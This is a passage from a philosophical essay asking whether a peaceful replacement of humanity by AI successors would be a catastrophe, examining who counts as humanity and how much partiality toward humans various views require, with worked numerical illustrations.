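Finding that most people are attached to human survival wouldn't show that they were right. In the 1950s most white Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people, and a larger sample wouldn't have improved their case. Agreement from careful thinkers wouldn't settle the matter either. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad, but philosophers on both sides of this debate would presumably do well on that test. Even on Williams's own theory, on which a person's reasons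 depend on what she cares about, a survey answer is only a first guess at her reasons, because she might care about something different after more thought than a questionnaire allows.

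## Whether AI successors could count as part of humanity

People who tell pollsters that they want humanity to survive may never have asked themselves who belongs to it. If AI successors belong, loyalty to humanity is a reason to hope that they do well, and people have no more reason to dread AI successors inheriting the Earth than to dread their own grandchildren inheriting it. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy us, partly because it might itself be humanity, or "at least much of what's worth preserving in humanity".

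The answer may depend on what the successors are like. They could be, for example, uploaded minds, AIs raised in human culture, or AIs with alien interests. An uploaded mind is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, with her memories and character. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) reports one guest's account of a Silicon Valley dinner party whose host was amazed to belong to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead. An AI raised in human culture is not a copy of any particular person, but it learned our languages from people who cared about it, and it likes music, keeps its promises and has opinions about football. An AI with alien interests is also conscious, happy and built by humans, but it spends centuries absorbed in the radio noise of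 distant stars and has no interest in stories or friends.

Whether any AI successors would be human depends on where we draw the boundary. The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives the best case for drawing it around the species. The economist Robin Hanson would extend our loyalty to everything that descends from us. Wallace's idea of an enriched humanity suggests a boundary around shared culture and values. Diamond's remarks about how we treat one another suggest a boundary around a shared form of life, which includes being born, growing up, needing other people, ageing and dying. Wallace and Diamond weren't writing about AI, so the verdicts in the last two rows of the table are inferred from their ideas.

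| Boundary | Who belongs | Defender | Uploaded minds | AIs raised in human culture | AIs with alien interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Members of *Homo sapiens* | Agar | No | No | No |
| Descent | Whatever comes from us and inherits our traits | Hanson | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Culture and values | Whoever carries on our traditions and cares about similar things | Wallace | Yes | Yes | No |
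| Form of life | Whoever lives through roughly what we live through | Diamond | At first | Depends how they live | No |

### The species boundary

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues against radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond what humans can do now. He holds that what is valuable for one species may not be valuable for another. A nest, for example, is very valuable to a wren but not to a cod. If he is right, a person who stopped being human might gain a life that is excellent for her new kind but lose much of what she had reason to value as a human.

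This view lets an opponent of replacement accept that the successors' lives are excellent for them and still say that their world contains little that human beings have reason to want, though the successors could also say that our world contains little that they have reason to want.

Agar's idea also seems to depend less on biology than on how creatures live. If half our neighbours turned out to be made of silicon, as in Savulescu's example, they would presumably still value the same birthdays and friendships as the rest of us. Sauchelli raises a similar difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, imagining that environmental damage leads our descendants to evolve into a new species. They still speak some of our languages, enjoy our books and improve on our technology. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but few people would say that humanity had died out.

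Biological descent can't be enough to make successors part of humanity either. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, by the year 802,701 humans have evolved into the childlike Eloi and the Morlocks, who eat them. Both are our descendants, but a reader who hoped humanity would have a future is unlikely to feel that her hope has come true.

### Sauchelli on who "we" are

Writers on existential risk (roughly, the risk of a disaster that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) often leave it unclear who "humanity" includes. Sauchelli thinks the answer depends partly on what kind of thing each of us is. According to animalism, you are a living organism, while according to the psychological approach, you are a mind or self, which your organism normally keeps going. The two views imply different things about what would happen to you if surgeons moved your brain into another body,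 with your memories intact. Many people think you would wake up in the new body, which counts in favour of the psychological approach.

If animalism is true, a non-biological machine can't be one of us. On the psychological approach, the answer depends on whether the mental states that make us who we are require living tissue. If they do, ordinary computers are still excluded, although a superintelligence with a biological brain might not be. Functionalists think mental states depend on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If they are right, Sauchelli argues, an AI with the right kind of mental life could be one of us, perhaps as an unusually gifted relative.

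Counting AI successors as part of humanity could change what counts as an existential risk. Nick Bostrom's influential definition covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes intelligent machines built on Earth as well as humans. Toby Ord uses the word "humanity", but says it should include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. By Ord's definition, humanity would survive a peaceful replacement by successors who were moral agents. An organisation that aimed to prevent existential catastrophes could therefore succeed even if humans died out.

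Sauchelli points out that these writers need a definition of "us" wide enough to include our evolved descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AIs. One option is to count *Homo sapiens* and any biological organisms properly related to it, by ancestry and perhaps also by culture. Transhumanists who hope to live on as uploads can't accept this definition, because they expect to survive without being organisms.

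Sauchelli doubts that an AI system, at least of the current type, could be one of us, mainly because it isn't clear that a digital system could have our kind of consciousness. Our assumption that the successors are conscious removes only part of this doubt, since their consciousness might be very unlike ours.

The argument works best for uploads. If you are a mind and an upload continues your mind, you will still exist after the last human body has gone, and you can care about that without any loyalty to your species. An AI raised in human culture doesn't continue anyone's mind. It is only the same kind of thing as you, as an intelligent octopus on an unknown planet would be if it had the relevant kind of mind. We wouldn't say that humanity had survived because such octopuses were thriving. So even if we knew what kind of thing each of us is, we still wouldn't know which other things of that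 kind belong to humanity.

Redefining "humanity" to include AI successors also can't remove the loss of human beings. Someone who would mourn human beings could accept the new definition and still mourn them.

### Mind children

Moravec's phrase "the children of our minds" suggests an argument. Parents normally hope that their children will outlive them, and aren't horrified if they become cleverer or reject some of their parents' opinions. Hanson, who did AI research from 1984 to 1993 before becoming an economist, develops this argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) and in his part of *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin, 2024). It has four steps:

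1. Evolution has given creatures two attitudes to others. They are suspicious of rivals who live alongside them and compete with them, but they indulge their descendants, even very different ones.
2. A descendant is whatever inherits the things that shape our behaviour. For at least ten thousand years, humans have passed on most of these through culture, not DNA.
3. People are giving AIs human traits such as laughter, friendship, law and curiosity, and those AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they build.
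4. Human-level AIs don't exist yet, so they can't be our rivals.

Hanson concludes that future AIs are "literally our descendants" and that it is a mistake to fight them for being strange. He compares this to banning space travel because people in space would one day outnumber people on Earth and might kill them. He argues that such a ban makes no sense today, because future people in both places would all be our descendants and we have no reason yet to take sides.

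The fourth step would stop being true during a peaceful replacement, because the last humans would live alongside the successors. Hanson accepts that once people on Earth and in space coexist, it might make sense to promote one's own side. By his own account, then, the last humans could treat the successors as rivals. He could answer that children also live alongside their parents without becoming rivals, but that assumes the successors are our children in the ordinary sense, which the argument was meant to establish.

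*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post written in reply to Hanson, objects to the second step. It asks which line of descent he means, since AIs inherit our memes (the ideas and habits people copy from one another) but won't inherit our DNA unless somebody takes a lot of trouble to preserve it. The post argues that when people protest the end of their genetic line, one lineage is objecting to competition from another, which isn't an evolutionary mistake. It adds that Hanson's definition would make the bacteria we excrete our descendants too.

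Hanson accepts consequences of this sort. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says he uses "descendants" as a technical term from the general theory of Darwinian selection. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, they are technically your descendants, and so is a novel you write or a computer virus you release. He adds that most such descendants don't deserve much indulgence. The most deserving are those that inherit more of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to meet these conditions well.

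But if even a pebble can be a descendant, descent alone gives us no reason to be loyal to anything. Hanson's own list of what matters is largely about what the descendant inherits, so an AI with alien interests would have a weak claim on us even though humans had built it. A reader's comment below the post adds that people's wish for human descendants needn't extend to AIs just because the word "descendant" can cover both. Natural selection favours people who indulge their descendants, but that doesn't show that we should. It also favours people who have as many surviving children as they can, and we don't think a couple who stop at two have made a mistake.

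### What parents' partiality depends on

A fertility doctor causes hundreds of children to exist, a sperm donor may pass his genes to dozens, and a piano teacher can shape how her pupils spend the rest of their lives. None of them is a parent to these children or has a parent's reasons to put them first. An adoptive mother may have done none of these things for her baby when she brings him home, but she is entitled to put him first from that day. She has taken responsibility for him, and over the following years they build their lives around each other. Genes may matter too, since many people feel drawn to a grown-up child they never knew they had, but adoption shows that they aren't necessary.

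Creating and training an AI doesn't yet make it humanity's kin. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* compares making good AIs to the problem parents have always had of making good people. The comparison is fair about the difficulty, but engineers who train a model and sell access to it haven't done what parents do, and a farmer who has never spoken to it has done even less. A family that brought up a young machine might be its parents in every sense that matters, but the machine's happiness wouldn't console their neighbours for humanity's replacement as it would console the family.

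Families can also gain members by choice. Japanese business families have long adopted grown men as heirs, sometimes because they had no suitable son, and regard the family as continuing through them. The heir takes the family's name and accepts its obligations, including the care of its graves. AI successors might join humanity in a similar way if people generally welcomed them and they wanted to belong. A technology company couldn't arrange this by itself, because it can't accept new members on everyone else's behalf.

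Even after such an adoption, people who were glad to see the successors flourish could still want there to be human children as well.

### Shared values and shared lives

Many people who worry about AI fear that it will discard things like love and laughter. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Partiality*, a podcast conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson says he is less worried, because minds of many kinds might have these things. When he tells people this, they answer that they mean the human versions, in the particular combination that humans have. Hanson isn't sure why he should care about that. Callard points out that the two sides have reached a standoff, since each has stated a preference without giving a reason for it.

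The culture boundary can't settle this disagreement, because AIs raised among us might share our jokes, our music and our ideas about fairness. It could also exclude some human beings. People in the year 3000 might find all our music ugly, think friendship is childish and have forgotten our religions. If humanity were only a matter of shared culture and values, it would exclude these people but include a community of machines that sang Schubert.

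Hanson wrote *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* after recording conversations about AI risk with Scott Aaronson, Katja Grace and others. He thinks the best single explanation for why people disagree about AI is how strongly they side with humans against AIs, much as some people side with their own race or nation. In his experience, those who side most strongly with humans also tend to believe in a human essence that will keep our descendants recognisable. He doubts that such an essence exists, and expects human values to change enormously even without AI. He suspects that people have stretched a useful instinct for taking sides into a general rule of distrusting whoever is most different. He was still making this argument in September 2026, in a post called "Don't Other AIs".

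Hanson hasn't shown that we have equal reason to be loyal to humans and AIs, though he may well be right about the future of human values. A son who joins a sect his mother despises is still her son, and a stranger doesn't become her son by sharing her opinions. Similarly, we treat human beings as members of humanity whatever they believe. Shared values might still allow others to join, much as many countries ask immigrants to pass a citizenship test that citizens by birth never take. On this view, people in the year 3000 would belong to humanity by birth, and AIs raised in our culture could join. AIs with alien interests would remain foreigners, though we should treat them well.

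A better reason to care about the human versions of things comes from the form of life they belong to. Laughter at a funeral is human partly because everyone in the room knows that they will die too. People who cook for a friend with a new baby have felt hunger and exhaustion themselves. A being that never ate, slept or needed anyone might understand all this very well, but without having lived it. This also explains why someone might care about human bodies without valuing human genes for their own sake. Finneron-Burns includes human bodies in her definition of "humanity", and Sauchelli objects that we would need a good reason to think this kinship matters before letting it guide our choices. The part that bodies play in ordinary human relationships is such a reason.

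If being part of humanity means sharing our form of life, some machines could qualify. Uploaded people would remember hunger and their parents, so at first they would still share much of our form of life. After five hundred years without bodies, and perhaps without any children among them, they might no longer share it. AIs raised in our culture could come to share more of it if they grew up slowly, depended on one another and could lose people they loved. Their designers would be deciding how much of it they shared.

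### Replacing a tenth in each generation

Suppose that successors arise gradually. Each generation replaces a tenth of the original human biology and a tenth of the original human practices, and brings up the next generation lovingly. The first generation gives its children artificial immune systems and lets a few old customs go. The third replaces pregnancy with artificial wombs. By the fifth, nobody sleeps, and by the seventh, nobody eats, so families no longer share meals. The ninth replaces most of the brain's neurons. After ten generations, or about 250 years, none of the original biology or practices are left.

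(If each generation replaced a tenth of what it had inherited, and not a tenth of the original, the change would slow down. After ten generations 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, would remain, and it would take 44 generations to get below 1 per cent.)

Sauchelli describes a smaller change of this sort, in which a ruined environment forces people to gradually replace nearly all of their bodies, keeping only their upper brains or nervous systems. An animalist has to say that these people have gone extinct, which is hard to believe, particularly if they later return to biological bodies and remember everything that happened.

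In the ten-generation story, someone whose loyalty is to the species would say humanity ended early, perhaps with the first generation that could not have had children with unaltered humans. Someone who cares about descent would say it never ended. For someone who cares about culture, the answer depends on whether a tradition can survive the loss of all its original parts if each generation teaches the next. Someone who loves our form of life would find less and less to love from about the middle of the story, but couldn't say in which generation that form of life disappeared.

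A successionist might therefore argue that because no generation differs much from its parents, loyalty should not lapse at any generation. It would then reach the tenth generation, whose members are physically just like machines that a factory could have built directly, so it should extend to the factory's machines too.

The first part of this argument fails because small changes can add up to a large one. Night falls even though no minute of the evening is much darker than the one before, and we can't say exactly when it begins. Similarly, we can reasonably be attached to humanity even if its boundary is vague. That attachment can weaken gradually as the things that justified it disappear, so someone who loves how humans live can reasonably care less about the eighth generation than about the second.

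The last step of the argument also leaves out how the change happens. English survived even though a speaker of Old English couldn't follow a modern newspaper, because each generation of children could talk to their parents. If everyone in England had switched to Finnish within one lifetime, English would have died there, however happy people were with Finnish. Similarly, humanity might survive a slow transformation but not a sudden replacement, even if both led to the same kind of being.

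An opponent of replacement can therefore accept the tenth generation as human and reject the factory's machines without contradicting herself. AIs raised by human families are a harder case for her. Like the tenth generation, they learned to speak from people who loved them and could talk to those people all their lives. They also share a history with us, although it is shorter than the tenth generation's and the change came all at once. If she thinks the slow transformation is no catastrophe, she has to explain why a faster one, with so much of the same inheritance, would be far worse than an ordinary human future.

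## How much weight partiality would need

The claim that replacement would be far worse than a human future is about how much worse it would be, so putting numbers to it shows how much partiality it requires. Suppose that a future with humans alone would contain *H* = 10¹² good lives, or a hundred generations of ten billion people, and that a future with successors alone would contain *S* = 10¹⁵ lives, each as good as a human one. These numbers are only for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones.

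If every life counts the same, the successor future is a thousand times as good as the human one. Someone who counts this way may think the catastrophe would be for humans to carry on alone. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that, according to many views on which it is good to create happy lives, we would "drastically curtail the value of the future" if we never created digital minds that were far better than us at turning resources into well-being. Partiality therefore has to outweigh a thousandfold difference in value before it can make replacement even slightly worse.

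### A multiplier on human lives

The simplest way to represent partiality is to count each human life as *m* lives. The human future is then worth *mH*, and it ranks higher only if

*m* > *S*/*H* = 1,000.

At that point the two futures are only equal in value. Replacement retains *S*/(*mH*) of the human future's value, so *m* must reach 2,000 for replacement to lose half of that value and 10,000 for it to lose nine-tenths.

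These results depend on how many successors there are. If there were as many successors as humans replaced, counting each human life double would make replacement a loss of half the value. So a modestly partial person could consider replacement by equal numbers a catastrophe and replacement by a thousand times as many a huge improvement. An opponent of replacement who thinks the number of successors makes no difference can't be relying on a multiplier for the value of each human life.

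A multiplier also has consequences when humans and successors live side by side. Suppose a hospital can either cure one human's migraine or cure equally painful migraines in 900 successors. Anyone who counts human welfare a thousand times over has to cure the human. An opponent of replacement who takes the successors' suffering seriously will find this hard to accept. She could say that her multiplier applies only to decisions about who comes into existence, not to the pain of those who already exist. But then she seems to value the existence of human beings rather than give extra weight to their welfare.

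### How much partiality other people allow

In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, Mogensen says he thinks it is permissible for people to care less about later generations because those generations are less closely related to them. (𝛿 is the yearly rate at which we discount future people's welfare because it comes later.) In his view, kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone. The addition shrinks with each generation but never falls below zero, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a living stranger.

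Mogensen uses this to test discount rates that look harmless. At 1.5 per cent a year, one person alive now counts for as much as 1,710 people living 500 years from now. Someone who accepts this also has to give one of us as much weight as 1,710 living strangers, which seems to him to require "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that we should never give future people less than 1/500 of the weight we give ourselves. One might object that humanity has no strangers, since everyone alive belongs to it. He replies that we could still ask how we would treat human beings discovered on other planets.

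If we may favour our own kind over strangers by a factor of at most 500, and the same limit applies to conscious machines, the human future counts as 5 × 10¹⁴ lives and is half as good as the successor future. With a tenth as many successors, though, the human future would be five times as good as theirs.

Some people are far more partial than this to their own families. Mogensen gives the example of a parent who buys her child an expensive present when a cheap one would have pleased him almost as much, and the money saved could have helped children in extreme poverty. Common sense permits this, even though it amounts to weighting her child's welfare at hundreds or thousands of times theirs. But common sense doesn't require it, and Mogensen thinks morality requires much less partiality. People do apply a multiplier of 1,000 within their families, but an opponent of replacement would have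 to apply it to a trillion people she will never meet.

Several philosophers who accept some partiality don't extend it that far. In *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, Bramble (2023) reports the views of two philosophers who think that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. He says that William MacAskill gives extra weight to the interests of people alive today, which wouldn't cover people born in 2300, and that Toby Ord allows that we may have special duties to our families and communities. Bramble doubts that partiality gives us any special reasons in this area. As we saw, both McMahan (writing separately) and Pugh and colleagues think that shared species membership gives us weak reasons at best.

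### Permission to choose the worse outcome

Moral philosophers have another use for a multiplier. Consequentialism, in its standard form, requires each of us always to bring about the best outcome, judged impersonally. Bernard Williams objected that this could force people to abandon the projects they had built their lives around. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, written thirty years before his lectures on the collective afterlife, answers this objection with what he calls an agent-centred prerogative. It lets each person give her own interests a certain number of times more weight than other people's. If we call that number *M*, she may choose a worse outcome as long as, for every better outcome she could have brought about,

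value of the better outcome − value of the chosen one ≤ *M* × what the better one would cost her.

Suppose a nurse could do 30 units more good by moving abroad, but would be 10 units worse off herself. If *M* is 5, she may stay at home, because 30 is less than 50. If she could do 60 units more good, she would have to go.

Suppose that all eight billion people now alive decide together whether to make way for successors. Suppose also, very generously, that giving up on human descendants would be as bad for each of them as losing a whole good life. Their total loss is then 8 × 10⁹ lives, while the successor future is better by *S* − *H*, or 999 trillion lives. They may refuse only if *M* is at least about 125,000. Scheffler leaves the size of *M* open, but it is hard to believe that anyone may weigh their own interests so much more heavily than other people's.

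Even if *M* were that large, it wouldn't follow that replacement was bad. Scheffler ranks outcomes from an impersonal standpoint, so the ranking is the same for everyone. The prerogative only affects what people are required to do. If the successor future ranks first, people who refuse to make way for it choose a worse outcome, although they may be entitled to. The prerogative also never forbids bringing about the best outcome, so it wouldn't forbid a successionist to work for replacement.

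*M* doesn't have to be a fixed number. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) raises a new objection to Scheffler's account and proposes a prerogative on which values, costs and reasons aren't proportional to one another. Such a prerogative might permit more or fewer refusals than a fixed *M* would, but no permission to refuse makes replacement the worse outcome.

### Closeness to people who don't exist yet

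A multiplier for human beings must be based on something that connects us to future humans but not to future AIs. Such a connection is puzzling because none of these beings exist yet, but people can have reasons now that depend on a relationship they will have later. An expectant couple can paint a nursery without knowing who will sleep in it, because they know that whoever arrives will be their child.

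Mogensen argues that a group can also have such reasons together. He imagines two mothers who each have a child drowning, while a stranger is drowning nearby. The mothers can save two of the three, but only if they cooperate. Each cares specially about her own child and has no special reason to prefer the other mother's child to the stranger. Yet together they have most reason to save their two children. In the same way, he thinks, everyone now alive may together have reason to favour the next generation, because its members will be our children. All the human beings who will ever be born will likewise be descendants of people now alive.

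So we have a tie to future humans that we needn't have to future AIs, but it weakens quickly. Someone born twenty generations from now, in about 500 years, will have roughly a million places in her family tree for ancestors of your generation, and you might fill one of them. Suppose we give our children's generation an extra weight of 1,000 and halve the extra weight in each generation after that. With ten billion people in each generation, the extra weight adds up to about 2 × 10¹³ lives. Adding the ordinary weight of the trillion people gives 2.1 × 10¹³, an average multiplier of only 21, so the successor future would still be nearly fifty times as good.

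Other ties between us and distant generations seem even weaker. People who live through the same events may feel some solidarity, but Mogensen thinks any reasons this gives us must be very weak. Besides, people in the far future won't have lived through the events we live through.

Some AIs could be closer to us than most future humans. Mogensen doesn't assume that kinship must be biological, so a machine that grew up in a family might count as kin. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we may have closer social ties to AIs who work as our advisers and assistants than to human strangers on the other side of the world. If these AIs deserve extra weight too, *m* shrinks, because it measures how much more weight humans get than successors. But most of the 10¹⁵ successors would live long after us and be at least as remote from us as the humans of their time.

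*Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (2024) argues that our concern for future well-being should fall over time, partly because we have special duties and because who will exist is contingent. This discount would reduce the weight of both distant successors and distant humans. If both populations were spread over the centuries in the same way, the ratio between them would still be 1,000. The discount would favour the human future only if the successors' lives came later on average.

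We are therefore probably closer to the next few generations of humans than to most future AIs, but we are hardly any closer to a human born in 10,000 years than to an AI successor created then. Love for humanity as a whole doesn't need such closeness, as the brass band example showed.

### A fixed loss for the end of humanity

We can represent this kind of attachment as a fixed loss, *L*, which occurs if humanity ends, however many people it would have contained. The reasons for including such a loss come from Cohen and Frick, who treat humanity as a valuable thing in its own right. Replacement is now worth *S* − *L*, and the human future ranks higher only if

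*L* > *S* − *H* = 999 trillion lives.

If the value of welfare adds up without limit, the end of humanity therefore has to be worse than losing 999 futures as large as the human one. Someone who believed this would have to make some very strange choices. For instance, she would have to value reducing the risk of humanity's end by one in a thousand about as much as all the welfare of the trillion people in the human future.

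The required loss is much smaller if extra lives add less and less value as their number grows. Suppose that *n* good lives have a total value of

*n* / (*n* + 10¹⁰).

A trillion lives are then worth 0.990 and 10¹⁵ lives 0.99999. The successors' lead falls to about 0.01, so the human future comes first for any *L* above that.

We can measure how much worse replacement would be by rounding both welfare values to 1 and scoring the empty world 0. Replacement then scores 1, and the human future scores 1 + *L*, where the extra *L* is for having humanity. So replacement keeps 1/(1 + *L*) of the human future's value.

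| *L* | Share of value that replacement keeps | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |

No figure in the table marks the point at which a loss becomes a catastrophe. A farmer who loses a tenth of her harvest has had a poor year, one who loses half may lose the farm, and a third is somewhere in between. If we take half as a rough threshold, *L* has to be at least 1, so humanity's existence, apart from how well anyone's life goes, has to matter at least as much as all the welfare in a world where welfare already adds about as much value as it could.

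Even then, replacement is halfway in value between an empty world and a human future. An opponent who says replacement is nearly as bad as an empty world needs an *L* of at least 9, which means believing that humanity's existence matters at least nine times as much as all the good in everyone's lives combined.

It is hard to see how we could find out how large *L* is. Our sorrow at the thought of humanity's end may be a poor guide, because Bramble argues that something can be sad without being bad. He imagines an old woman who dies with no living friends or relatives, and her most precious possessions go into the bin. He finds this deeply sad, but doesn't think it makes the world worse in any way. He also imagines a future utopia in which people have accomplished everything they could in art, science and morality, and unanimously decide to have no more children. He sees nothing to regret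 when humanity ends there, even without successors. If he is right, *L* could be zero in that case, though someone who values humanity might answer that people in our position still have much left to do.

The assumption that value levels off also makes the value of human welfare depend on how many happy beings exist elsewhere. Suppose we learned that 10¹⁵ happy aliens had always lived in a distant galaxy. By the formula above, the welfare of a trillion future humans would then add only about a hundred-millionth as much value as we had thought. It seems odd that our great-grandchildren's happiness should matter so much less because of aliens they will never meet. An opponent who wants *L* = 1 to be enough has to accept this or find a reason to leave the aliens out of the count. If she leaves them out because they aren't part of our world, she may also have to explain why the AI successors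 are part of it.

### When humans could keep a small share

So far we have compared a world of humans alone with a world of successors alone. If the two could coexist, humans might need very little. Let *e* be the share of resources that humans keep, and let *r* be the welfare they get from each unit of resources, as a fraction of what successors would get from it. Coexistence then produces (1 − *e*)*S* from the successors and *erS* from the humans. Compared with giving everything to the successors, the cost is

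*e*(1 − *r*)*S*.

Like Shiller, Shulman and Bostrom expect artificial minds to get much more well-being than humans from the same resources, which would make *r* small. In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life, so an *r* of 0.01 is a reasonable round figure. The table shows what humans would get, and what would be given up, for three values of *e*.

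| Share of resources humans keep (*e*) | Human lives | Net cost in good lives | Cost as a share of *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 | 990,000 | 0.0000001% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 billion | 99 billion | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1 trillion | 99 trillion | 10% |

(With *r* at 0.01, humans who used all the resources would have ten times as many lives as *H*. We can suppose that without successors they would never reach most of those resources. If *r* were 0.001 instead, the cost in the top row would rise only to 999,000.)

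In the top row, coexistence is better than replacement if *L* is more than 990,000 lives, about a billionth of the 999 trillion it had to exceed when the alternative was humans alone. But 10,000 lives over a hundred generations is a village of a hundred people at a time, which might not preserve much of what anyone loves about humanity. A share of one ten-thousandth would support ten million people at a time, about as many as live in Portugal. *L* would then have to exceed 99 billion lives, which is still about ten thousand times lower than the threshold with humans alone.

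Someone who uses a multiplier instead of a fixed loss gains much less from coexistence. However many humans there are, each human life uses resources that could have supported 100 successor lives, so coexistence is better only if *m* is more than 100. The average multiplier of 21 that we got from kinship is too low.

Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise of this kind. They compare three policies, which are giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and digital minds the rest. Someone who simply adds up welfare should think the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. An ordinary human might think it at least 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds could make even that small share enormously valuable. Shulman and Bostrom compare the compromise to the common view that societies may protect minorities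 who are expensive to support, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They think the hard part would be ensuring that neither side later violated the other's interests.

Coexistence gives up little welfare, so it is much easier to show that replacement is worse, but not that it is far worse. If someone pays five pounds to keep an old photograph, we learn that it is worth at least five pounds to her, but not that losing it would be a catastrophe. Suppose *L* is worth a million lives. Coexistence in the top row is then better than replacement by 10,000 lives, in a world of 10¹⁵. If welfare adds up without limit, *L* has to be about 10¹⁵ lives for replacement to lose half the value of coexistence. If the value of welfare levels off, *L* = 1 is again enough.

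## For whom replacement is a catastrophe, and what that permits

A woman who thinks humanity's survival matters more than any number of happy machines may be speaking for everyone, for human beings, or only for herself. Her attachment might support any of three conclusions:

- Replacement is worse from any standpoint, so a being with no tie to humanity would also have reason to prefer the human future.
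- Replacement is worse from our standpoint, so human beings have reason to prefer the human future, though other beings may not.
- Replacement isn't worse, but it is fitting for human beings to grieve over it.

If someone's attachment to humanity supports only grief, she shouldn't call replacement a catastrophe, because "catastrophe" here means an outcome far worse than the human future. People can be right to grieve a loss even when things go better without what they lost, as Timmerman's family were right to be sorry about missing the Louvre although they had a better holiday without it.

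The phrase "a catastrophe for humanity" can also mislead, because it suggests harm to people, as when a flood harms the residents of a town. Peaceful replacement does little harm of that kind, since everyone alive lives out a full life and the people who would have come later never exist. So if replacement is a catastrophe for us, that must mean we have reason to judge it a catastrophe.

### Better relative to whom

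Ordinary rankings have the form "A is better than B". If value can be agent-relative, some rankings have the form "A is better than B relative to S", where S is whoever is judging. When Anna and Ben meet in the final of a school chess tournament, Anna's winning is better relative to her father, and Ben's winning is better relative to his. Agent-relative value changes the ranking itself, while Scheffler's prerogative changes only what people may choose.

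The main objection is that "good relative to me" may mean only "wanted by me". Anna's father wants Anna to win, and it isn't clear what it adds to say that her victory is good relative to him. If it adds nothing, then "replacement is a catastrophe relative to us" means only what successionists already know, that we very much don't want to be replaced.

A defender can reply that what people want sometimes differs from what they have reason to want. A gambler may want to bet the rent money on a horse, but that doesn't make the bet good relative to him. A mother with severe depression may feel nothing when her baby recovers from an illness, but his recovery is still better relative to her because she is his mother. On this account, an outcome is better relative to someone if she has reason to prefer it, given who she is and what she is connected to. She can be wrong about what she has reason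 to prefer, so calling an outcome better relative to her is more than a report of her wishes.

But the reply works only if being human, like being a mother, gives people a reason of this kind, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. If Williams was right that our reasons depend on our motives, "better relative to her" comes close to "what she would want after careful thought", which brings the reply closer to the objection than a defender would like. People who call something a catastrophe are also normally asking others to agree. A defender who means only that human beings have reason to dread replacement should say so, or her listeners will think she is claiming more.

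### An alien observer and the successors looking back

Imagine an alien with no tie to humans or their successors who has studied the history of both. If replacement were worse from every standpoint, she would be mistaken not to mind it. But it is hard to say what she would have missed. She knows that the successors' lives are as good as ours, and humanity's final value, as we saw, gives her no obvious reason to prefer our way of life to theirs. To change her mind, someone would have to show her that human life is better, and they couldn't do that by pointing to their love for humanity.

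She could still accept that replacement is worse from our standpoint, just as a referee can see that a defeat matters more to the losing team than to him. She might also think our grief is fitting and send her condolences. She could do all this without wishing that things had gone differently.

The successors would probably be glad of how things had gone, but this tells us very little about whether the outcome was good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), points out that nearly everyone is glad the process that created them didn't produce beings with different values. If we mistakenly filled the future with creatures who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad too. By the same reasoning, the alien would discount our satisfaction that evolution on Earth led to humans.

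Carlsmith prefers to ask whether the people who could have shaped the future differently would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't. He imagines explaining to Aristotle why slavery is wrong. If Aristotle came to agree, he would be glad that he hadn't prevented later generations from abolishing it. Carlsmith is discussing changes in values, but we could ask the last humans a similar question. Suppose they came to know the successors very well, thought hard about what was ending, and were glad to have made way. It would then be hard to argue that replacement was worse even from the human standpoint. If they still wished there would be more humans, that would be some evidence that replacement was worse from that standpoint.

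The successors could also grieve without wishing that humanity had survived. Consider a man born to his father's second wife after the first died young. He may visit the first wife's grave with his father and be truly sorry that she died, but he can't easily wish she had lived, because then he would never have been born.

### What current defenders of humanity claim

Nina Panickssery makes the relative claim openly in her 2025 post *Why I am not a successionist*. Successionists often ask her why her definition of value should require "biological meat-humans". She agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify, but says her opposition comes from "a preference toward my own kind". She compares it to her preference for her relatives over random people with similar traits. She wouldn't have her family sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.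 In a reply to a reader, she says it would be "weird" to tell him that he should prefer her family to his own, though she expects they both want their species to exist.

So Panickssery needs to show only that replacement is worse from our standpoint, which is what she argues. Her family example doesn't quite support this, because it includes sterilising and killing people. In a fairer version, her relatives would all choose not to have children, and kinder strangers would eventually move into their houses. She might still mind a great deal, but we would know she wasn't objecting to force.

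Panickssery also says that biology has hardwired the preference into her. One reader answered that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Another thought the comparison unfair, because people can keep some natural preferences without sacrificing their other goals. That is true of a preference for one's own kind if humans and AIs can coexist comfortably. If they compete for the same resources, Panickssery needs a reason for keeping this preference other than its biological origin.

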